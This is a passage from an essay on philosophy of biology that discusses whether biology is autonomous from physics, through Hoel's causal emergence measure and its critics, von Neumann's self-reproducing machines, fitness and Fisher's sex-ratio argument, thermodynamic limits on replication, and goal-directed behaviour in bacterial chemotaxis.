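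In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) argues that a higher-level explanation only has to do as well as the physical one for the physical detail to be left out. Robertson starts by asking why biologists mostly don't need to pay close attention to physics if the physical facts fix the biological ones. Atoms would not be stable under classical physics, so organisms could not exist without quantum mechanics. Yet the revolution in physics that began in the early twentieth century barely changed ecology.

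Robertson argues that a fact can be autonomous of some lower-level facts and not of others, just as a region of a country can govern itself in some matters and depend on the national government in others. This view rejects the choice between the two answers philosophers have tended to offer. One is full autonomy, on which the biological facts could have been different even if all the physical facts were the same. The philosopher Barry Loewer has pointed out that Fodor could not mean this, because Fodor accepted that the physical facts fix the rest. The other is that autonomy is only apparent, and that biologists ignore quantum mechanics because the equations for a wildebeest are too hard to solve.

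Robertson's account of generalised autonomy builds on Woodward's conditional irrelevance. Lower-level detail is relevant because changing it can change the higher-level facts, but once those facts are fixed, some of the detail makes no further difference to the effects being explained. If this is right, ecologists can ignore quantum mechanics because of how the world is, and even a mind able to solve every equation would find the same detail irrelevant to the same effects. This account improves on Woodward's appeal to what scientists can know.

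Conditional irrelevance does not solve Franklin-Hall's problem, however. "The repressor is off the DNA" makes further detail irrelevant to transcription, but so does the nearly empty "some condition sufficient for transcription holds". Conditional irrelevance limits how much a description can leave out for a given effect, but it does not determine which description within that limit is best.

On Robertson's account, autonomy is also compatible with reduction. Physicists can derive much of thermodynamics from the behaviour of molecules, yet once a gas's temperature, pressure and volume are given, the exact positions of its molecules make no difference to how it expands. Many biological kinds may likewise be both reducible and autonomous. Generalised autonomy therefore gives nonreductive physicalists an objective reason to take higher-level explanations seriously, but it doesn't show that reduction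 fails.

### Can a coarse description carry more causal information?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the bolder claim that a higher-level description sometimes has more causal power than a complete lower-level one. He introduced this idea, which he calls causal emergence, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) offers it as a way to find a causal role for a system's larger scales, which philosophers have struggled to do. He accepts that the lowest scale fixes all the others, so he intends the claim to be compatible with physicalism.

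His measure is effective information. Take a system with n possible states, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that state i leads to state j at the next step. An experimenter puts the system into each state equally often and records what happens. If qⱼ is how often state j then results overall, the effective information is

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

Effective information is the mutual information between an experimenter's interventions and their effects. It is high if each state reliably leads to its own outcome. It is zero if every state has the same effects, whether those effects are random or certain.

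Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. From the eighth it stays where it is. If the experimenter starts the system in each state equally often, every state also turns up 1/8 of the time at the next step, so:

- each of the first seven states contributes log₂[(1/7) / (1/8)] = log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.193 bits;
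- the eighth contributes log₂[1 / (1/8)] = 3 bits;
- the average is (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we group the first seven states as A and call the eighth B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. Starting the system in A and B equally often gives log₂[1 / (1/2)] = 1 bit for each, so the average is 1 bit. By this measure, the two-state description has almost twice as much causal information as the eight-state one.

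Grouping states reduces the maximum information a description could carry, but can increase the share of that maximum it achieves. A system with eight states could carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the detailed description achieves only 18 per cent of that. The grouped description could carry at most 1 bit, but achieves all of it. Hoel compares the gain to error-correcting codes, which get a message through a noisy telephone line more reliably by sending it more slowly. Similarly, a biologist who records only that a nerve cell fired, and ignores the random jostling of its ions, has a more reliable link between cause and effect.

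McKenzie reports that Brennan Klein and colleagues applied the measure to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species. They generally found larger gains from grouping in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. How interesting that result is depends on what the gain means.

### The same experiment at both levels

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the gain comes from comparing two different experiments. Starting the system in each of eight states equally often means starting it in A seven times out of eight, whereas starting it in A and B equally often puts it in state 8 half the time. A fair comparison of the two descriptions would use the same spread of interventions for both.

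The spread that Hoel uses for the grouped description gives each of the first seven states a probability of 1/14 and the eighth a probability of 1/2. For the detailed description, each of the first seven states then turns up 1/14 of the time at the next step, and the eighth half the time. The calculation becomes:

- each of the first seven states contributes log₂[(1/7) / (1/14)] = 1 bit;
- the eighth contributes log₂[1 / (1/2)] = 1 bit;
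- the average is 1 bit.

The detailed description now does as well as the grouped one. The two also match under the other spread. If the experimenter starts the grouped system in A 7/8 of the time and in B 1/8 of the time, it carries 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8, or about 0.54 bits. Both levels therefore carry 1 bit in one experiment and about 0.54 in the other. Aaronson argues that anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to, so with matching spreads the exact state can never be less informative. He still accepts higher-level causes, such as scratching his nose because it itched, and thinks they pose no problem for a reductionist.

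Hoel has defended separate spreads in several ways. In 2016 he suggested that nature may push some systems into their higher-level states about equally often. Eberhardt and Lee reply in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that this is an empirical question about each system, so the measure describes what a system could do if something drove it in the right way. In *Engineering Emergence* (2025), Jansma and Hoel argue that someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" and does not weight them by the number of atoms in each. That is a sensible way to test a switch, but an experimenter who puts the switch up half the time also puts its atoms into an "up" arrangement half the time, and a detailed description that uses the same experiment does no worse than the higher-level one.

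Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, draws a similar conclusion about causal powers. Any intervention on a higher-level state is also an intervention on the lower-level state that makes it up, so describing the system more coarsely adds no new causal powers. Dewhurst still thinks that the measure is useful for finding patterns that allow efficient prediction, and that such patterns are real.

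Eberhardt and Lee also show that maximising effective information can discard detail that matters. In one of their examples, a three-state system moves to state 3 with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the grouped description is better by Hoel's standard. But state 3 is twice as likely to follow state 1 as state 2, so the difference between them is relevant by Woodward's test. The same problem arises in biology. Total cholesterol combines two kinds of particle with different effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind is raised.

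Conditional irrelevance avoids the dispute over spreads because it compares the effects of different interventions, regardless of how often an experimenter carries out each. By contrast, Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, find that all the measures of causal strength they study require a choice of spread. Eberhardt and Lee prefer to avoid that choice, and they choose how finely to describe the cause based on the effect. For example, a very coarse description of a penalty kick is enough to predict whether the ball will go left or right, but predicting exactly where it will cross the line takes a much finer one.

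### The 2025 versions

Hoel now accepts that the original theory had mathematical flaws, and in *Now published* he says effective information was the part that left some people unconvinced. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces it with a score equal to determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high if each state reliably leads to one next state, and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same next states. Hoel bases the score on the idea that a strong cause is both sufficient and necessary for its effect.

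The new score is the old information divided by log₂ n, the most that a system with n states could carry. In the example with eight states, when each description's states are equally likely, the score is 0.18 for the detailed description and 1 for the grouped one. The scores are 1/3 and 1 with the spread of interventions that made both descriptions carry 1 bit, and 0.18 and 0.54 with the other matching spread. Hoel is therefore right that the gain no longer depends on using different spreads for different levels.

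But the gain now comes from using fewer states. Under the matching spread, both descriptions carry the same 1 bit about what happens next, and the grouped one scores higher because it does so with two states instead of eight. This is close to what Gebharter and Eronen measure as proportionality, since in both cases a description is penalized for distinctions that make no difference. Hoel's thermostat example fits this interpretation. The exact state of every particle in a room is sufficient for a reading of 20°C but not necessary, because many other arrangements would give the same reading, whereas the temperature is both sufficient and necessary. This leaves open whether the temperature is a stronger cause or only a neater description of the same cause, which is the question Putnam and Sober disagreed about in the case of the peg.

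The theory also requires some uncertainty at the lower level. Hoel agrees that causal emergence disappears if every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. Setting aside quantum measurements, the basic equations of classical and quantum physics meet both conditions for an isolated system. Hoel answers that only a model of the whole universe would be perfectly isolated, and that such a model has no outside from which anyone could intervene. This answer fits biology, since every cell is open to its surroundings. But much of the noise that grouping removes may then come from what a model leaves out, and a reductionist can say that a wider physical model would remove it too.

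The other main change is that the 2025 version counts every scale that raises the score above that of the finer scales beneath it, rather than only the single best scale. A cell's molecules, organelles and overall state could therefore all count at once. Jansma and Hoel extend this from one chosen sequence of groupings to all possible groupings, of which a system with eight states has 4,140. They have tested the method on model systems with at most 40 states, and assume that the researcher knows every transition probability in advance. Even if a biologist recorded only whether each of the 493 genes of the bacterium JCVI-syn3A was on or off, it would have 2⁴⁹³ possible states, or about 10¹⁴⁸.

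## Do reproduction and natural selection need concepts that physics lacks?

Natural selection happens when organisms vary, pass their variations on to offspring, and differ in how many offspring they can expect to leave. To explain a trait by selection, a biologist therefore has to know which things are parents and which are their offspring, and a record of moving atoms does not include this information. A physical account of evolution has to deal with two terms that do not appear in the record, "reproduction" and "fitness".

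### A description used twice

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs to reproduce itself. He started from a puzzle, which he described in lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Organisms make others as complicated as themselves, and through evolution they have produced more complicated ones. Yet machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, since a machine that builds another needs both a full description of it and rules for building it.

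Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers. They include rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and units that join or cut other parts. He asked whether these parts could form a machine that would go on to build copies of itself. His solution, in the 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, has three units:

- A takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
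- B copies any description without acting on it.
- C controls the other two. It makes A build the machine described, makes B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. If the combined machine A + B + C receives the description φ(A + B + C), then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

produces another (A + B + C) with its own φ(A + B + C), and the new machine can do the same.

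The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. If it used the description only as instructions, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains that copying the description without interpreting it avoids this regress.

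Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and B's copying of it to the duplication of genetic material, five years before Watson and Crick published their model of DNA. Cells do use DNA both as instructions and as a template for copying. To make a protein, a ribosome reads a gene's RNA copy three letters at a time. To copy the DNA itself, enzymes match single letters, and they work in the same way whether or not a stretch codes for a protein. Von Neumann also noted that the comparison is inexact, because a gene probably contains only cues, whereas φ describes the whole machine. A new bacterium also inherits membrane and working ribosomes from its parent, and it could not use its DNA without them.

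### Why a growing crystal does not qualify

A crystal in a suitable solution builds more of its own structure out of dissolved material, and if it breaks, the pieces keep growing. Von Neumann noted that crystals reproduce themselves by any naive definition, although nobody wants to say that they do. To exclude them, he proposed that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo inheritable mutations.

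His machine has this ability if its description also covers a unit D that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the part describing D gives the next generation both an altered unit, D′, and the altered description, so later generations have D′ too. A change to the part describing A, B or C usually makes the next generation sterile. An ordinary crystal has no separate description to change. Each layer repeats the last because the same molecules fit together in the same way, which leaves little to vary and pass on.

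Under von Neumann's condition, the difference is partly a matter of degree. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that the first genes were clay crystals that passed on irregularities in their structure. In 2007 Theresa Bullard, Bart Kahr and colleagues tested the general idea on crystals of another substance and found that crystals grown from pieces of a parent inherited some of its defects but acquired too many new ones to work well as genes.

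Von Neumann explained how parts can be organised so that the whole reproduces, but he took the parts as given. He admitted that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half, because he did not explain how real molecules come to behave like muscles or cutters. If he had chosen parts as large as organisms, he would have assumed what he wanted to explain, and if he had chosen parts as small as atoms, he would have got stuck in questions about the structure of matter.

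The analysis applies to a machine shop as well as to a bacterium, so its concepts are no more biological than Kitcher's pairing and separation. The concept of a description also seems available to physicists. A chain of parts describes a machine if changing the chain produces corresponding changes in what A builds. An experimenter could test this by altering the chain, just as geneticists alter a stretch of DNA to test what it does.

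### Fitness without a common physical basis

Biologists usually measure fitness by the number of offspring an organism can be expected to leave in its environment, and this may differ from the number it actually leaves. If lightning kills one identical twin before she has children and her sister has three, the twins were still equally fit. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, saying that fitter organisms left more offspring would explain nothing.

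Suppose that one type of asexual organism makes up a share p of a population and leaves w₁ offspring on average, while the rest leave w₂. Its share in the next generation is

p′ = p w₁ / [p w₁ + (1 − p) w₂]

The ratio of the first type to the rest is therefore multiplied by w₁/w₂ in every generation. With a 10 per cent advantage, the first type grows from a tenth of the population to nine tenths in about 46 generations (ln 81 / ln 1.1), because the ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9.

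The source of the advantage makes no difference to this calculation. A bacterium may have an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and an aphid may have a colour that hides it from ladybirds. These traits share no physical property that accounts for their success, and fitness has endless possible physical bases, so it is an extreme case of multiple realizability.

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that fitness has many physical bases. According to a note by Sober, Rosenberg argued that this supports a kind of reductionism about fitness. Sober argued in 1984 that it makes generalisations about fitness irreducible. By 1993 he was defending reductionism for particular events while still rejecting it for higher-level laws. The formula above does not settle the matter, because it is arithmetic and would be equally true of two sums of money growing at different interest rates.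 The biological claim is that particular organisms have particular fitnesses. Each of these has a physical explanation, but the explanation has to include the organism's surroundings, as with the moths on dark and pale bark.

### Why males and females are about equally common

Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, which Kitcher contrasted with the Mad Mechanist's list of conceptions, uses fitness in a more interesting way. Suppose a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 200 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the average male has 10 offspring, four times the average female's 2.5. A parent of sons can therefore expect more grandchildren than a parent of daughters. The table compares parents with four young each.

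| | 20 males, 80 females | 50 males, 50 females |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of the average male | 10 | 4 |
| Offspring of the average female | 2.5 | 4 |
| Grandchildren from four sons | 40 | 16 |
| Grandchildren from two sons and two daughters | 25 | 16 |
| Grandchildren from four daughters | 10 | 16 |

If parents differ in an inherited tendency to have sons, a stronger tendency will spread while males are scarce. The advantage of having sons shrinks as males become more common, and disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If males outnumbered females, parents of daughters would have the advantage.

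Sober's *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* uses Fisher's sex-ratio argument to show how biological models work. Like laws, these models have an if/then form. They describe what will happen under certain conditions without specifying where those conditions hold. Fisher's argument requires that mating is random and that pairs of parents differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. If a condition fails, the result may not hold. In 1967 William Hamilton showed that if two females lay their eggs in an isolated spot, and their young mate only with one another before the daughters leave, selection favours about one son for every three daughters. Fisher also reasoned in terms of the resources parents put into their young. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, selection leads to two daughters for each son.

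Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used Fisher's argument as an example of an explanation that does not trace the actual causes of an outcome. An ordinary causal explanation of a population's sex ratio would describe its earlier ratios and the events that changed them. An equilibrium explanation shows that the population would have reached the same ratio from a wide range of starting points and by many routes.

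A bacterium that kills male embryos had left butterflies in Samoa with about 100 females for every male, so a surviving son could expect about 100 times as many offspring as a daughter. In 2007 Sylvain Charlat, Gregory Hurst and colleagues reported that the ratio had returned to about 1:1 in fewer than ten generations, because the butterflies had evolved a way to suppress the bacterium's effect. Fisher's argument alone would have let someone predict that the ratio would tend toward 1:1, but not how or how quickly.

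A reductionist can object that physical explanations of equal sex ratios already exist. In mammals, chromosomes separate at meiosis so that about half of the sperm carry an X and half a Y, which is why about half of the young are male. This explains the ratio in each generation without reference to grandchildren, and it may be most of the explanation if mammals rarely vary in their tendency to have sons. But in birds the mother's egg determines the sex of the young, and in many turtles the temperature of the nest does. Fisher's argument applies to all of these cases, and it explains why selection tends to work against a mutation that biases the ratio.

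Philosophers disagree about whether equilibrium explanations are causal. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many models in which selection leads to the best available trait are explanatory even though they are too idealised to represent the causes at work accurately. On David Lewis's broader view of causal explanation, any information about an event's causal history can help to explain it, including the information that every likely history leads to equal numbers of males and females. Whether or not equilibrium explanations are causal, physics uses them too. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and a physicist can explain this without knowing where it started. Fisher's argument differs in its variables, which are males, females, parents and offspring.

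### The heat that a bacterium must give off

The physicist Jeremy England tried to connect reproduction with thermodynamics. When one bacterium becomes two, the change is practically irreversible, and irreversible changes increase the total entropy, or disorder, of a system and its surroundings. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England used this to derive a lower limit on the heat that a self-replicator gives off.

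1. For any small change in a system at a steady temperature, the probability of the change divided by the probability of its reverse equals e^(q/kT), where q is the heat released, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant.
2. Averaging over all the arrangements of atoms that count as "one bacterium" and all those that count as "two bacteria" gives a similar rule for the whole process, as an inequality. The less likely the reverse process is, the more entropy the forward process must produce.
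3. If each replicator copies itself at rate g and turns back into its ingredients at rate δ, the rule becomes

Δq/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δq is the average heat released in making one copy and Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, in units of k.

England applied the general rule to *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. England assumed that the reverse process, in which a bacterium turns back into food, is less likely than the spontaneous breaking of all the roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds in its proteins, each of which lasts about 600 years. The calculation gives a minimum of about 42 kT of heat for each bond, or 6.7 × 10¹⁰ kT in total, with a smaller correction for the entropy inside the system. A real bacterium gives off about 220 kT for each bond, a little over five times the minimum. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow?* reports England's view that bacteria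 are unlikely to evolve to the limit, because they have many tasks besides dividing.

The general rule in step 2 is well supported. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's relation again from different assumptions and adds a similar one that also holds for quantum systems. The problem is step 3, because *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky 2024) shows that no replicator can both copy itself and turn back into its ingredients at a constant rate per individual. Thermodynamics requires spontaneous formation to be favoured over decay by as much as copying is favoured over its own reverse. If most replicators disappeared by spontaneously turning back into their ingredients, most would also have to form spontaneously, and then they would not be replicating.

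Real organisms avoid this contradiction because they decay into something other than their ingredients. A dead bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen. If δ is the death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the right-hand side of England's formula is only 7.6. The entropy produced is about 3.3 × 10¹¹, over 40 billion times as much, so the inequality is true but useless. Kolchinsky also doubts the assumption that turning back into ingredients is always slower than ordinary decay. For RNA, this reversal can be far faster if enough of a by-product of copying is present, which undermines England's estimate that a self-copying RNA molecule works close to its thermodynamic limit. The figure for *E. coli* depends on a similar but more plausible assumption.

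England acknowledges that the physics takes biological categories for granted. In a 2012 draft, England imagined showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement of the atoms in a flask and asking how many live, healthy *E. coli* each one contained. A physicist could then group the arrangements by the microbiologist's answers and calculate with the groups. England writes that self-replication happens "relative to an observer", since someone else could group the same arrangements differently. This goes a little too far, because the groups are useful only if bacteria really do tend to produce more bacteria, but the concept of a bacterium still comes from the microbiologist.

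### What the laws of physics must allow

Some physicists, including Eugene Wigner, claimed that organisms could not reproduce accurately unless the laws of motion had been tailored for the purpose. In *Constructor Theory of Life*, the physicist Chiara Marletto (2014) argues that ordinary laws are enough. Constructor theory is a proposal to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that can bring about a transformation and remain able to do it again, as a catalyst does.

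Marletto assumes "no-design laws", under which simple things such as water, light and small molecules can do only simple tasks, and only with limited accuracy. Anything that performs a complicated task accurately must therefore follow a recipe made up of small steps. It also wears out, so something must renew both it and its recipe. The new recipe cannot come from the laws of physics, which contain no designs, and if it came from a different recipe, that one would need a source too. So it must be made by copying the old recipe piece by piece. The copying also needs error correction, which requires the pieces to be of distinct kinds, like the four letters of DNA. If every value in a continuous range were allowed, there would be no way to tell an error from a correct value.

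A self-reproducer under such laws must therefore consist of a recipe, which it copies, and a "vehicle", which it builds by following the recipe. Von Neumann chose this scheme partly because a string of symbols is easier to copy than a machine with parts joined in every direction. Marletto argues that accurate reproduction is impossible without this scheme. Even a perfect scanner could not keep duplicating a whole bacterium accurately, because without a recipe it could not tell a defect from a feature. Evolution could still have started with crude replicators such as short strands of RNA, which are simple enough to form by chance.

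Of the physical approaches, Marletto's does the most to bring reproduction into physics. It treats copying as a physical transformation in which an object with some attribute, together with raw material, becomes two objects with that attribute, plus waste. The argument shows that life is possible under ordinary laws, which Wigner disputed, but it doesn't show how likely life is or explain why any particular organism exists. It also relies on a biological concept in one place. Marletto defines no-design laws as those that do not contain the design of biological adaptations, so deciding whether a law qualifies requires knowing what an adaptation is. Researchers are still working out how to test the theory. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) suggests disturbing the surroundings of living and artificial systems that maintain themselves, and comparing how the systems respond.

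### Natural selection among molecules

Rosenberg argues that physics can explain natural selection without drawing on biology, because selection begins with molecules. It starts once some molecules promote the production of more molecules like themselves and variants do so at different rates. He regards the principles of natural selection as the only real laws in biology, though some philosophers deny that evolution has laws at all. The rest of biology, in his view, is the history of what selection has produced on Earth. He later called this position Darwinian reductionism.

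Selection occurs among molecules. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks, and kept transferring samples to fresh tubes. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and copied itself much faster. In such a tube, a molecule's fitness is little more than the rate at which the enzyme copies it, which a chemist can measure.

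One of Rosenberg's examples shows how history and chemistry combine in an explanation. DNA uses the base thymine where RNA uses uracil, which takes less energy to make. Another base, cytosine, sometimes turns into uracil spontaneously, which causes a mutation if it happens in DNA and isn't corrected. Cells have a repair system that removes uracil from DNA. If DNA normally contained uracil, the system could not pick out the mistakes, so thymine is worth the extra energy. A mistake in RNA spoils only one of many disposable copies, so uracil is good enough there. Chemistry explains how these bases behave, and selection acting on those differences explains why cells use thymine in DNA and uracil in RNA.

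Rosenberg admits that his position depends on counting selection as part of physics. If the principles of selection were not physical, he concedes, antireductionists would win easily, because every part of biology relies on selection to give its functional terms their content. He assumes that the principles hold because of physical and chemical regularities. Spiegelman's experiment makes this reasonable for RNA, and once things copy themselves at different rates, the change in their proportions follows by arithmetic. But the general principle covers aphids as well as RNA, and the concept of fitness lets biologists state it for both.

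Rosenberg also thinks explanations by selection are incomplete until molecular biologists fill them in. Some butterflies have eyespots on their wings, apparently because the spots draw birds' attacks away from the body. He thinks this shows only how eyespots could have evolved. A full explanation, in his view, would identify the genes involved, the alternatives they made available to selection, and the steps by which one alternative replaced the others. In the buckeye butterfly, a gene called Distal-less is active at the centre of each future eyespot. If researchers kill the cells there, no eyespot forms, and if they move the cells, an eyespot forms in the new place.

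Kitcher could reply here too that the two explanations answer different questions. Rosenberg has the stronger argument when the question is why one defence evolved and not another, since that depends on which variations the ancestors' genes could produce. But the molecular explanation would still have to include the birds, and it would rely on biological concepts to identify the genes. As Rosenberg notes, biologists identify a gene such as Distal-less by its evolutionary history and by the effects for which selection has preserved it.

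## Does goal-directed behaviour need to be described in terms of goals?

Unlike a butterfly's eyespots, which can draw a bird's attack without the butterfly doing anything, behaviour requires an animal to act. A salmon swims from the sea to the stream where it hatched, and if rocks block one channel it takes another. Biologists say it swims upstream in order to spawn. Whether they need the words "in order to" depends on what makes behaviour goal-directed, and on whether they could describe that without mentioning goals.

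### Persistence and plasticity

In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour by observable signs such as persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it still heads for its goal after something disturbs it, and plastic if it can reach that goal from many starting points and by various routes. Ernest Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If it rises, the kidneys remove more water, and if it falls, they hold water back while other tissues release some.

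*What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* (Nahas and Sachs) reports a recent attempt to measure persistence and plasticity. Persistence is measured as how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. Plasticity depends on how much the system's path lengthens when it starts farther from the goal. On these measures, goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

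A marble in a bowl fits this definition, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if nudged, yet few people would say that it has a goal. Ernest Nagel therefore added that whatever corrects a disturbance must be able to vary independently of the disturbance. The marble's position determines the force that pushes it back, whereas kidney disease can change how the kidneys respond to the same amount of water. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure, and argues that no version of the approach has excluded the marble while also identifying a single goal for each process.

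### Why biologists wanted a new word

Explaining something by its goal or purpose is called teleology. By the 1950s many biologists were uncomfortable with the word because it suggested a designer, a vital force, or a future event causing an earlier one. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling all goal-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognise goal-directedness without implying that goals bring themselves about.

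*Teleonomy* (Dresow and Love, 2023) traces how biologists have used the word. Mayr took it up in 1961 and narrowed it to processes that follow a programme, chiefly one written in DNA. Bird migration counts because the programme exists before the journey starts, so no future event has to act on the past. Evolution does not count because it follows no programme, and neither does the fall of a rock, which results only from physical laws. But the evolutionary biologist George Williams used the word for the study of what traits are for, and the molecular biologist Jacques Monod applied it to almost everything about organisms, including their anatomy.

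Dresow and Love call teleonomy "an amorphous and arguably unnecessary concept". It lost its appeal once philosophers argued that natural selection makes some teleological explanations respectable. Ernest Nagel objected to Mayr's version because the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. Okasha adds that genes respond to conditions inside and outside the cell, so calling the genome a programme that starts and directs a behaviour is at best a metaphor.

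### How a bacterium finds food

We can more easily judge what describing behaviour in terms of goals adds when we know the mechanism, and few mechanisms of behaviour are known as well as the one that controls how *E. coli* swims. The bacterium swims by rotating several long threads called flagella. It moves in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new, random direction. It can make a run last longer, but it cannot steer towards food.

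1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind food molecules, such as the amino acid aspartate. Inside the cell, an enzyme called CheA is joined to the receptors.
2. When the receptors hold little food, CheA is active and attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate drifts to the motors that turn the flagella and makes them reverse. The bundle of flagella comes apart and the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal soon fades.
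4. If a run happens to take the cell towards more food, the receptors bind more of it and CheA becomes less active. The cell tumbles less often, so the run continues.
5. Two further enzymes then cancel the change. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, while CheB removes them. Within seconds or minutes, depending on the size of the change, CheA returns to its usual activity, although there is still more food around than before.

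Because the last step is slow, the methyl groups reflect the food concentration from a few seconds earlier, while the receptors respond to the current concentration. The cell uses the difference to detect whether conditions are improving.

In an example with invented but realistic numbers, a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds towards food and 1 second away from it. Ignoring tumbles and sideways movement, a pair of opposite runs brings the cell 4 micrometres closer in 2.2 seconds. At that rate, about 1.8 micrometres per second, it gets a millimetre closer in about nine minutes.

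Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, call the return to the original activity precise adaptation. It keeps the cell sensitive over a very wide range of concentrations. Without it, a cell in a moderately rich spot would stop tumbling and could not respond when it swam somewhere richer. In 1997 the physicists Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model of how adaptation could be exact without finely balanced amounts of protein. In a simplified version, let A be the activity of CheA and m the average number of methyl groups on a receptor. CheR adds the groups at a steady rate r, and CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate bA. Then

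dm/dt = r − bA

and the number of groups stops changing only when A = r/b. The food concentration does not appear in this result, so CheA always returns to the same activity. Changing the amount of CheR changes r, and so changes the level to which CheA returns, but CheA still returns to whatever its level was before the food arrived. Engineers call this integral feedback, and they use it to hold a car at a set speed on a hill.

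In 1999 Uri Alon, Leibler and colleagues tested the idea in bacteria altered so that the researchers could control how much CheR the cells made, from about half the normal amount to about 50 times as much. They added a large dose of aspartate and filmed the cells. Across this roughly hundredfold range, the cells returned to the tumbling rate they had before the dose. That rate varied greatly with the amount of CheR, and so did the time the cells took to return to it. The model also accounts for the variation in recovery time. A large dose shuts CheA down almost completely, so the receptors gain methyl groups at the rate r, and more CheR means a faster recovery.

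The bacterium resists some disturbances better than others. *Exponential Signaling Gain at the Receptor Level Enhances Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2014) reports that cells with about seven times the normal amount of all the signalling proteins had the same steady output as ordinary cells. But according to *Robust Signal Processing in Living Cells* (2011), doubling CheY or CheZ alone halves the cells' performance, measured by how far they spread across soft agar. CheY and CheZ act after the feedback loop, so the loop cannot correct an imbalance between them.

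### The same behaviour with and without the goal

The goal-level description is much shorter: *E. coli* swims in order to reach food. The two descriptions predict different things.

| Situation | Prediction from the mechanism | Prediction from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cells start at various distances from food | They drift towards it at a speed that can be calculated | They gather at the food |
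| A sand grain turns a cell round | The cell starts to drift back after a few more runs | The cell heads for the food again |
| Someone raises the food concentration equally everywhere | The cells stop tumbling for a time, then tumble normally again | No change, since nowhere is better than anywhere else |
| The cells meet a chemical that binds their receptors but is useless as food | They gather round it | They ignore it |
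| A mutant lacks CheR | It hardly ever tumbles and cannot find food | None |
| A different species of swimming bacterium | None, until someone works out its mechanism | It gathers at food |

Experiments favour the mechanism where it and the goal description predict different behaviour. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland quickly mixed bacteria into a stronger solution of food, and the cells swam smoothly for a while even though no direction led to more food. Julius Adler had shown in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can barely use and ignores others that it uses readily.

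The last row supports describing behaviour in terms of goals. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* also collects around food, but its signals work in the opposite way to those of *E. coli*. Food makes its CheA more active, and CheY with phosphate makes the cell run. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2004), which compares models of the two species, also describes two extra feedback loops in *B. subtilis*. Someone who assumed that it had the *E. coli* mechanism would get its behaviour backwards, but knowing only that it needs food would be enough to get it roughly right. This is another case of multiple realizability. As with the gene circuits in Fang's examples, a physicist can state what the species have in common, which is that both drift, on average, towards higher concentrations of certain molecules. Describing those molecules as food also explains why the bacteria drift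 towards them in particular.

### A cell with several ways to avoid trouble

*E. coli* persists, but it has few ways to reach its goal. The single-celled pond organism *Stentor roeseli* has several. It is trumpet-shaped, attaches itself to a surface and draws in food with a ring of beating hairs called cilia. In the early 1900s the zoologist Herbert Jennings squirted an irritating powder at it and reported that it first bent away, then reversed its cilia to push the powder off, then contracted, and finally let go and swam away. Researchers in 1967 failed to find this order, and for decades few people took Jennings's report seriously. But the 1967 researchers had used a different species of *Stentor*, which prefers to swim.

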